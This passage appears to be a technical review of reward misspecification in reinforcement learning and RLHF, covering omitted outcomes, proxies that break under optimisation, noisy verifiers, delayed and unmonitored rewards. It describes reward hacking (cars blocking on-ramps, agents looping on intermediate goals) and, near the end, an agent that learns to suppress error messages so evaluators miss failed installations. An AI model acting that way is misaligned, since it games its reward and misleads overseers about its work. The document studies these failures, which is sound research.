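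Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a dimension as the value it adds per unit of resources it uses. When the assistant's presentation has reached 2, another unit of effort adds only about a quarter of a point, but freeing that unit lowers accuracy by a whole point. If returns did not diminish and presentation and accuracy always traded one for one, shifting effort between them would leave the total unchanged, no matter how low the floor was.

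The theorem does not imply that every omission is catastrophic, because there is a limit to how bad many outcomes can get. For example, a summary that nobody can understand is about as useful as no summary. But an agent with access to a company's bank account can lose far more than its work was worth.

How much harm an agent does also depends on how well it optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent maximising almost any fixed reward based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as a result below a safety threshold, which is no higher than the value of acting with no information. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, so serious harm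 takes skill. Limiting an agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful, just as the recommender produces useful results early in its optimisation. To make the reward safe at full capability, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. However, the result covers only fixed rewards, and developers can revise theirs.

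### When omission does little harm

Both proofs assume that letting an omitted dimension fall allows the agent to raise a rewarded one. That assumption fails under joint production, where the agent cannot get the measured result without the unmeasured one.

Suppose the assistant draws road maps and is rewarded for how reliably drivers arrive. Nobody checks the maps for accuracy, but drivers need maps that are both accurate and readable. If a map works only as well as the weaker of these two qualities, the reward is the smaller of √*p* and √(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of effort spent on presentation. An even split earns 0.71, and a 90-to-10 split in favour of presentation earns only 0.32. Maximising the reward therefore leads to the even split and the full value of 1.41. When the evaluator scored presentation alone, the 90-to-10 split earned the higher reward.

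Mathematical reasoning may work partly like the map. A verifier that checks only the final answer leaves the reasoning out of the reward, but sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analysed a common training method, GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after incorrect reasoning, and *q* the share of answers with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

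$$\text{correct reasoning: }\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\quad \text{incorrect reasoning: }\frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about 1.0 and incorrect reasoning about −0.43. Training therefore favours correct reasoning without anyone checking it. If a false shortcut happened to produce right answers more often than sound reasoning did, α would be below β and training would favour the shortcut.

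Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training that rewarded correct answers but not correct reasoning. They gave each version up to 1,024 attempts at problems from a mathematics competition, AIME, and counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to judge the reasoning. The trained version did better at every number of attempts. The benefit was less clear on easier problems, and there was none on a set that included physics. Even late in training, many of the right answers to easy training questions came with flawed reasoning.

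On other tasks, the model can reach the answer without its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They cut the written reasoning short at successive points to test whether the model's answer depended on it. That dependence fell during training on 19 tasks. They also gave the reasoning to a second model to test whether it was enough to determine the answer, and this measure fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

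Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without written reasoning. It did about as well as before on tasks where both measures had ended low, but was 18 points less accurate than the version that wrote out its reasoning on tasks where at least one had ended high. This pattern fits joint production because answer-only rewards preserved useful reasoning mainly on tasks where the model needed it. When they added a reward for either property, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same.

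Leaving an outcome out of the reward can also be harmless when earning the reward doesn't interfere with that outcome. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot, rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, has no reason to make the kitchen worse. If it maximises its reward, the owner gets at least two clean rooms. Proving that a higher reward never means a worse result is much harder. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent can choose its actions at random, a proxy guarantees this only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does or gives all behaviour the same reward. For example, a robot that cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and nothing else earns more reward than one that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, but the owner would prefer the second robot. A proxy fails their test if any such pair of policies exists, even if training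 would never produce them.

### Correlations that disappear under optimisation

Designers often leave an outcome out of the reward because something easier to measure seems to track it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose success is ordinarily proportional to how much bleach it uses. That correlation can break once the robot optimises for bleach use, because pouring bleach down the drain would then count as success.

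Rewarding presentation can reverse its correlation with accuracy. Suppose an evaluator compares three assistants that have half a unit, one unit and two units of effort, and each splits its effort evenly between presentation and accuracy. They score 0.5, 0.71 and 1 on presentation, and each gets the same score on accuracy as on presentation. Presentation predicts accuracy perfectly here, but only because both depend on total effort. If one assistant has a fixed unit of effort and is rewarded for presentation, it can improve presentation only by taking effort away from accuracy, so accuracy falls as presentation rises.

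*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. After training, however, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them do not move at all.

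The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Higher (less negative) is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Simulated task | Proxy reward | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

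In all three tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The last column shows that the agents could have behaved better.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether optimising a proxy does harm depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. If these are rare enough compared with real differences in quality, a very high score still usually indicates good work. If they are more common, the highest scores come mostly from error and further optimisation becomes useless. Beyond that, the correlation between score and quality turns negative and further optimisation does harm. A legal reasoning model described in *Better Call Reward* (2026) fits the middle case. Its proxy reward, based on surface features of the answers, rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero.

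One way to preserve a correlation is to keep the agent in the situations where people observed it. The KL penalty used in RLHF limits how much the agent's actions change, but small changes can add up over many steps. In the insulin simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised combinations of situation and action that were rare under the base policy. Agents trained this way did better than the base policy on all three tasks, although only slightly on the pandemic task. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent.

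### Leaving the other outcomes alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can make an incomplete reward useful. Both proofs assume diminishing or constant returns. The first change requires the agent to keep every omitted dimension at its starting level. The designer then sets the proxy reward to

$$R(x_{\text{rewarded}})=V\big(x_{\text{rewarded}},\,x_{\text{omitted}}^{\text{start}}\big)$$

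Because the omitted dimensions stay fixed, any gain in the proxy reward is an equal gain in true value. Suppose the assistant starts with a quarter-unit of effort on each task and half a unit unused, which gives its work a true value of 1. If it can neglect accuracy, it puts all its effort into presentation, and the true value is still 1. If it must keep accuracy at its starting level of 0.5, it can put only three quarters of a unit into presentation, but the true value rises to 1.37.

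The agent must protect dimensions that nobody has listed, so researchers have looked for general measures of side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reviews some of them. Relative reachability penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach desirable states. Attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, on the theory that such actions probably affect the true objective too. These measures can only approximate the condition in the proof.

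### Updating the reward

The second change lets the designer check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy reward, replace it or switch the agent off. This isn't enough by itself, because the agent could destroy a lot of accuracy for a tiny gain in presentation before the first check. To rule that out, the designer would have to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted dimension only to free resources that the rewarded dimensions can use.

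With an efficient agent, the designer should reward the dimensions to which true value is currently most sensitive. Small increases in the proxy reward then also increase true value. Suppose the assistant spends 0.8 of its effort on presentation and 0.2 on accuracy, for a total value of 1.34. More effort would add value at a rate of 0.56 on presentation and 1.12 on accuracy, so the designer rewards accuracy. The agent shifts effort toward accuracy, and the total value rises until the split is even. If the designer doesn't intervene at that point, the agent will start to neglect presentation.

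The agent must change the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks, and it must not interfere with the designer's updates to the reward. The designer can combine the two remedies by rewarding the most and least sensitive dimensions at each check and holding the rest fixed, which eventually leads to the best feasible state. But this requires knowing the current level of every dimension and how much it matters, so it helps when a reward can mention only a few dimensions at a time, but not when the evaluator never sees accuracy.

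Developers already do something similar when they retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons of the agent's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with small language models, using a larger reward model instead of human evaluators. In the first round, the larger model's score collapsed when the agent moved far from its starting point. Later rounds avoided the collapse, especially when each new reward model learned from the comparisons from every round so far, but a small gap between the reward model's score and the larger model's score remained after the fourth. Restarting the agent from its original state each round worked best, because agents that had already over-optimised a flawed reward were hard to repair. The larger model's score also defined good work, so the experiment tested whether retraining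 corrects a reward model's mistakes, not whether it recovers outcomes that evaluators cannot see.

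## Does it matter whether an outcome is noisy, late or never seen?

The reward captures many outcomes only partly, because an evaluator may measure them with error, learn of them months later, or see them only sometimes. Random error mostly slows learning. Delay leads designers to reward early signs of success, and an agent may then produce those signs without going on to achieve the outcome. The effect of an unseen outcome depends on what the training procedure assumes about it.

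### Errors that cancel out

Suppose that an evaluator's score is the true value of the result plus an error ε, and that the error averages zero for every policy π:

$$R=V+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\mid\pi]=0\ \text{ for every } \pi\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi]=\mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi]$$

If the errors average zero for every policy, the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest average value, however large the individual errors are. The same holds if the errors average 0.2 for every policy, because this raises every policy's average reward equally. Unlike an employer of risk-averse workers, a developer therefore has no reason to give a noisy measure less weight.

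Training works from samples, though, and noise makes samples less informative. Suppose that two answers differ in true value by Δ and that each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ. After *n* scores of each answer, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For the true difference to be twice the standard error, the agent needs

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

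scores of each. If Δ is 0.1 and σ is also 0.1, that is 8 scores. If σ is 1, it is 800.

A short training run can therefore teach the cleanly measured quality and miss the other. Suppose the assistant practises presentation on one set of tasks, where σ is 0.1, and accuracy on another, where σ is 1. After 100 scores of each option, it can easily tell good presentation from bad. For accuracy, the standard error is still 0.14, larger than the difference it is trying to detect. If training stops there, the behavioural weight on presentation will be too high even though the reward weights are right. More training would fix this. Presentation also loses its advantage if the assistant receives only one total score for both qualities on every task, because the noise in the accuracy part then obscures differences in both.

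The errors must also be independent each time an answer is scored. A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons learns some mistakes by chance, and it repeats them whenever it scores the same answer. Longer training gives the agent more time to find these mistakes instead of averaging them out.

### Checks that pass wrong answers

A verifier that returns 1 or 0 cannot have errors that average zero for each answer, since a right answer can only lose by a mistake and a wrong one can only gain. What matters instead is how much more often right answers pass. Let TPR be the share of right answers that pass, FPR the share of wrong answers that pass, and *a* the share of a policy's answers that are right. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the average reward is

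$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,a,\qquad J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

*J*, known as Youden's index, is 0.6 when the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.3. Each extra right answer then still raises the expected reward, but by only 60 per cent as much as with a perfect verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how training with such a verifier changes a language model. It finds that wrong answers take over if *J* is below zero but die out if *J* is above zero, with noise mainly affecting how long that takes.

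Mistakes in real tests are less random than this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites already in use that pass some wrong programs. If a task's tests passed many wrong programs from one family of models, they tended to pass many from other families too, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. Training still did not make the wrong answers more common in any of the three families. The theory predicts this for tests that are too lenient but still favour right answers on average.

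When a reward covers several dimensions, a low *J* on one of them slows learning and also reduces that dimension's effective weight. For example, a rubric might give formatting and accuracy a weight of 1 each, while the judge assesses formatting well (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) and accuracy poorly (TPR 0.7, FPR 0.4). Going from always wrong to always right then raises the average reward by 0.9 for formatting but only 0.3 for accuracy. Formatting therefore has three times the effective weight of accuracy, however long training runs.

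A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each verdict *c* with (*c* − FPR)/*J*. For accuracy, a pass becomes 2 and a fail about −1.33, which average to 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses this kind of correction. The corrected rewards are unbiased but vary more from one score to the next, which can make learning less stable. In the paper's experiments on balancing a pole on a moving cart, reducing the variance without correcting the bias generally failed to produce the best policy, while doing both helped in several cases.

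Errors are most harmful when the agent can influence them. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.3 and underrates short ones by 0.3. If the agent starts by writing equal numbers of each, the errors average zero, so the bias doesn't show up in the overall average. Yet the agent gains 0.6 every time it replaces a short answer with an equally good long one. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the advantage of long answers easier to detect.

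### Outcomes that arrive late

A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for only γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its size, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is 37 per cent after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. Suppose a coding agent can save one unit of work now by taking a shortcut, or two units 200 steps later by writing clearer code. The later saving counts for only 0.27 units, so the agent takes the shortcut. Discounting therefore gives late outcomes too little weight, unless the designer also cares that much less about them. Setting γ to 1 solves this only for results that arrive before training ends.

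Delay also adds noise, because the effects of other actions mix with those of the action being evaluated. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error of the same size, the variance of the total is 100 times that of a single step. By the formula above, the agent needs 100 times as many trials to learn what one action contributed.

When an outcome comes late, designers often reward an early sign of it instead, much as medical researchers measure blood pressure rather than wait to count heart attacks. The usual risk is that the sign may stop predicting the outcome. But even rewarding a real and necessary step towards the outcome can go wrong, because the agent may repeat that step forever.

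*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate goal, but each attempt succeeds only with probability ε. The intermediate goal has a reward of −1, because reaching the final goal takes some sacrifice. The agent can stay there or move on to the final goal, which gives a large reward *M* and returns it to the common state. The aim is to maximise average reward per step.

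Let ε be 0.01 and *M* be 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the intermediate goal and one at the final goal. It earns 99 over those 102 steps. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate goal a proxy reward of *M*/20, or 5, and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
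| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the intermediate goal | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises the proxy goes to the intermediate goal and stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get in this world. The final goal gives 20 times as much proxy reward as the intermediate one, but the agent can collect it only about once every 102 steps.

An agent that maximises the proxy reward *r̂* stays if the intermediate goal is worth more than the common state and

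$$\hat r_{\text{intermediate}}>\frac{\hat r_{\text{common}}+\varepsilon\,\hat r_{\text{final}}}{1+\varepsilon}$$

With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99 is enough to trap the agent, and 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the reward for the final goal. But the wait must be long. A proxy reward of *M*/20 traps the agent only if ε is below 1/19. If the wait in the common state averaged 15 steps instead of 100, always moving on would earn 6.2 per step in proxy reward, and the agent would do what the designer wanted.

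### When evaluators reward promising situations

Such a reward can also arise unintentionally from people's judgements, because people often prefer a situation for what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes their taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

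When people compare short clips of behaviour instead of written answers, the standard way of fitting a reward model assumes they add up the rewards within each clip. But they might also count the rewards they expect after the clip ends. If they do, and each pair of clips shows single steps from the same state, then with enough data the learned reward for a state matches its expected future reward, apart from a constant. In the three-state world, with ε at 0.01, an agent trained on this learned reward stays at the intermediate goal whenever *M* is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward mixes present and future reward.

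Even a small share of future reward in the mixture can make staying the best policy under the proxy. If that share is β, this happens whenever ε is below β/3 and *M* is above 9/β². For a share of one tenth, the agent must have less than about a 3 per cent chance of leaving the common state, and the final reward must be above 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem applies only to the three-state world. In general, the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely revisit the state that matters most but can easily remain in a promising state with little value of its own.

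Some trained agents have behaved this way. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. In a 2018 experiment, a learned reward favoured being near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it rode in circles around the goal. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then lengthen the time. If evaluators reward that first minute, the AI could repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because curing the patient would end the reward.

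Rewarding progress can still be useful because it speeds up learning, and in 1999 Ng and colleagues described a safe way to do it. In the simplest version, the designer assigns each state a progress score and rewards the *change* in that score. If the intermediate goal scores 5 and the common state 0, the agent earns 5 for arriving, earns nothing more for staying, and loses those 5 points over the rest of the cycle. Always moving on therefore remains the better policy. But the designer must know which part of the reward represents progress, and people's comparisons do not separate that part from the rest.

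### Rewards that count even when nobody sees them

An early sign is a poor substitute for an outcome that the evaluator sees only sometimes. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot whose owner is often out. Spilling water is just as bad when the owner is away, but the robot gets no reprimand. Treating the reprimand as delayed would not solve the problem, because the water may dry before the owner gets home.

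The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the reward for each action. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor's state might be whether the owner is at home, and one of its actions might be calling the owner over. The agent tries to maximise

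$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r^{E}_t+r^{M}_t\big)\right]$$

where *r<sup>E</sup>* is the reward from the environment and *r<sup>M</sup>* is the reward from the monitor, often a cost for being watched. A truthful monitor either shows the agent the exact value of *r<sup>E</sup>* or returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observed". The monitor affects what the agent sees but never the value of *r<sup>E</sup>*, so an unseen spill still counts against the robot.

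This is an easier problem than most language models face in training, because the agent can tell from the ⊥ symbol that information is missing. When a rater scores an answer without checking its facts, the model can't tell from the score that they went unchecked.

### Zero, ignored or unknown

Parisi and colleagues compared several ways for a training procedure to handle ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, some cells give −10, and each step under monitoring reduces the reward by 0.2. In one version, the agent can ask for monitoring at any step; in another, it has to press a button in one of the cells to turn monitoring on or off. The best policy in both is to reach the goal while avoiding the penalties and unnecessary monitoring. The results were the same in all 100 runs of each method.

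| Unseen reward | Agent can ask for monitoring | Agent must use the button |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored; asks only on reaching the goal | Crosses penalty cells, turns monitoring on, then goes to the goal |
| Ignored | Asks at every step | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on; moves at random if it is off |
| Estimated from rewards seen earlier | Avoids penalties and never asks | Avoids penalties and turns monitoring off |

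If an unseen reward counts as zero, harm that the agent doesn't observe appears to carry no penalty. The agent gives up 0.2 in reward to see the reward of 1 at the goal, for an apparent gain of 0.8, and avoids seeing any penalty. A proxy reward that omits an outcome has much the same effect.

An agent that ignores unseen rewards learns only from complete information, so it learns nothing about how to act without monitoring. This happens in the version with the button whenever monitoring is off.

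In the successful method, the agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each cell and uses that average whenever it sees ⊥. Once the agent has seen the penalty for a cell, it avoids that cell even when unmonitored. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the best policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent keeps exploring and can reach every situation again, and every reward is visible under some circumstances. An agent that could always see the rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

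### Paying to find out

The method still requires the agent to seek out observations of the reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its reward. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent cannot learn this without pushing it at least once.

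Many algorithms encourage exploration through optimism, which means assuming that anything untried is valuable until experience shows otherwise. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step to the left, while the large coin is worth 1 and is five steps to the right. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values are about 0.10 and 0.95. An optimistic agent that starts by valuing each coin at 2 estimates 1.98 for going left and 1.90 for going right, so it goes left. It collects the small coin but does not see the reward, so it keeps its estimate and goes left again next time. It also avoids pushing the button, because it already values the coins highly and expects the button only to add a penalty.

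Their algorithm separates exploring from earning reward. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation and makes the least-tried combination a target. The agent heads for the target if

$$\frac{\log t}{N_t}>\bar\beta$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far, *N<sub>t</sub>* is the number of times the agent has tried the target, and β̄ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The logarithm grows slowly, so exploration becomes rarer but never stops. To find its way to a target, the agent uses a separate set of estimates, trained on whether it has reached the target. It can always observe that, even when the monitor hides the reward.

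The tests included small grids with distracting coins, quicksand and toxic clouds, and a river whose current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. Each environment was tested with five monitors. One hid nonzero rewards at random half the time. To see rewards under the others, the agent had to ask, press a button, find the one available expert or carry out a sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs, only the new algorithm found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of environment and monitor. The optimistic agent was the fastest when the world was predictable and all rewards were visible, but it settled on worse policies even when rewards were only hidden at random.

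### Rewards that can never be seen

If a reward is never visible, exploration can't reveal it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the policy that does best under the worst rewards consistent with what the agent could ever observe. The agent assumes that each reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. Suppose that one path leads to a snake, a second to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never find out which. It chooses the gold, so it will never get the treasure even if the third path leads there.

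An agent that was pessimistic from the start would never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore has the agent spend some episodes trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. In the rest, the agent tries to earn as much as possible while assuming the worst about any reward still unseen. Exploratory episodes become rarer as training goes on. The number of steps the agent takes with a clearly inferior policy has a proven upper limit proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of observing a reward. If that chance is 1 in 20, the limit is 20 times what it would be if the chance were 100%.

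Kazemipour and colleagues tested this on a grid with a snake, gold, treasure and some cells whose penalty of −10 the agent could never see. Their agent learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when monitoring revealed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. It needed about 30 per cent fewer steps when it was given the monitor's rules in advance. The 2024 exploration algorithm kept entering the cells with hidden penalties because it never revised its random initial estimates of their rewards. Pessimistic initial estimates would have fixed this. On 48 further benchmarks, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on 5.

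Pessimism helps only if the agent has an alternative whose reward it can see. If nobody ever checks the assistant's accuracy, assuming the worst subtracts the same amount from every answer, so the assistant chooses between answers on presentation alone.

The remaining possibility is to infer an unseen reward from similar cases. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained neural networks to control a plant-watering robot. The reward was 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. When the robot could see rewards in only the left half of the room, it learned to water plants about equally well in both halves. Without generalisation, this problem has no reliable solution, because nothing the robot observes rules out different rewards on the right.

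Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered them at about the same rate as the plants, although the network received a different code for each type. To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models' predictions should be similar for familiar plants and differ for unfamiliar ones. At each training step, the method drew ten models and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic one.

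In this experiment the robot could see the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained five new kinds of plant. An ordinary agent watered three of them at least occasionally. The cautious agent watered those three 59 to 81 per cent less often and ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more. Its caution depended on how unfamiliar a plant looked rather than on whether the plant needed water.

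## What does an agent learn when its evaluator sees only part of what it did?

Human evaluators who see only part of what happened still pick a favourite, guessing at the rest, so their feedback doesn't go missing as the plant-watering robot's reward does. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early example in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it was holding it and rewarded it.

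*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what an agent learns when its evaluator has to guess at what the agent did out of view. Standard RLHF trains the agent to look good to the evaluator. If the trained agent is worse than the best possible agent, then compared with that agent it either makes evaluators overrate its work more, gives up real value to make them underrate its work less, or does both.

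### How good a run looks

Let *h* be everything that happens in one run and *o*(*h*) the part the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The true return *G*(*h*) counts everything the evaluator cares about, seen or unseen. After seeing *o*, the evaluator gives each possible run *h*′ a probability *B*(*h*′ | *o*). The apparent return is the average true return under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h)=\sum_{h'}B\big(h'\mid o(h)\big)\,G(h')$$

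If two runs produce the same log, the evaluator can't tell which one happened. When one run is worth 10 and the other 0, and the evaluator thinks the better run is 80 per cent likely, both have an apparent return of 8.

The evaluators in this model choose between logs by apparent return, using the same formula that RLHF uses for comparing answers. Standard training, however, treats each choice as a verdict on the run itself. Given enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent return, apart from a constant, and the agent maximises the average apparent return *J*<sub>obs</sub> instead of the average true return *J*:

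$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big]\qquad\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[G(h)\big]$$

The same thing happens with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the agent on comparisons without a separate reward model.

For each run, the overestimation error *E*<sup>+</sup> and the underestimation error *E*<sup>−</sup> are

$$E^+(h)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(h)-G(h)\big)\qquad E^-(h)=\max\big(0,\;G(h)-G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big)$$

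In the example, the evaluator overestimates the worthless run by 8 and underestimates the good one by 2. A bar over either symbol means its average over a policy's runs.

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy π with a policy π\* that is truly the best. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if

$$\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi^*)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

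so evaluators overestimate it more and it looks better to them. They base the name on a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, which doesn't require the agent to intend anything. The trained policy shows overjustification if

$$\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi^*)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi^*)$$

so evaluators underestimate it less but it does worse work. For example, a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Going through last week's work for the whole hour would inform the adviser better, but it would leave no time for planning.

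### Hiding a failed installation

In the first of two simulated tasks, the agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The evaluator reads only the log, and the agent can keep a failure out of it by adding a few characters to the command to suppress error messages. A success appears in the log either way. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further *r*.

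Suppose the log reports the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it failed and hid the failure, for a return of −4 − *r*. If the evaluator believes with probability *p<sub>H</sub>* that the agent hid a failure, the apparent return is

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1+p_H(-4-r)=1-p_H(5+r)$$

An open failure has a return of −4, and the evaluator can see that. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than reporting it if 1 − *p<sub>H</sub>*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, or

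$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

When *r* is 1, the agent learns to hide failures unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. This threshold falls if the evaluator minds hiding more, to 50 per cent when *r* is 5 and 10 per cent when *r* is 45.

The table gives average returns when CUDA installs successfully half the time, *r* is 1 and *p<sub>H</sub>* is 0.5.

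| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values it at −2, an overestimate of 3. Hidden failures happen half the time, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. The best policy here is to log errors, which gives an average overestimation error of zero, so hiding them is deceptive inflation. The agent would log its errors if *p<sub>H</sub>* were above the threshold.

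A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always help. Installing CUDA is worth attempting only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. If it succeeds one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, *p<sub>H</sub>* = 0.5 | Apparent return, *p<sub>H</sub>* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
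| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

A fairly trusting evaluator again teaches the agent to hide errors. With a suspicious evaluator, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This behavior, called overjustification, removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5.

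The agent would not learn to stop, whatever the value of *p<sub>H</sub>*. A hidden attempt either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so if success is possible, the attempt looks better on average than stopping.

### Logs that the evaluator doesn't want

In the other task, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. With a verbose setting, successes are logged too, but so is detail that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with installing Python alone, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − *r*, and a failure −1.

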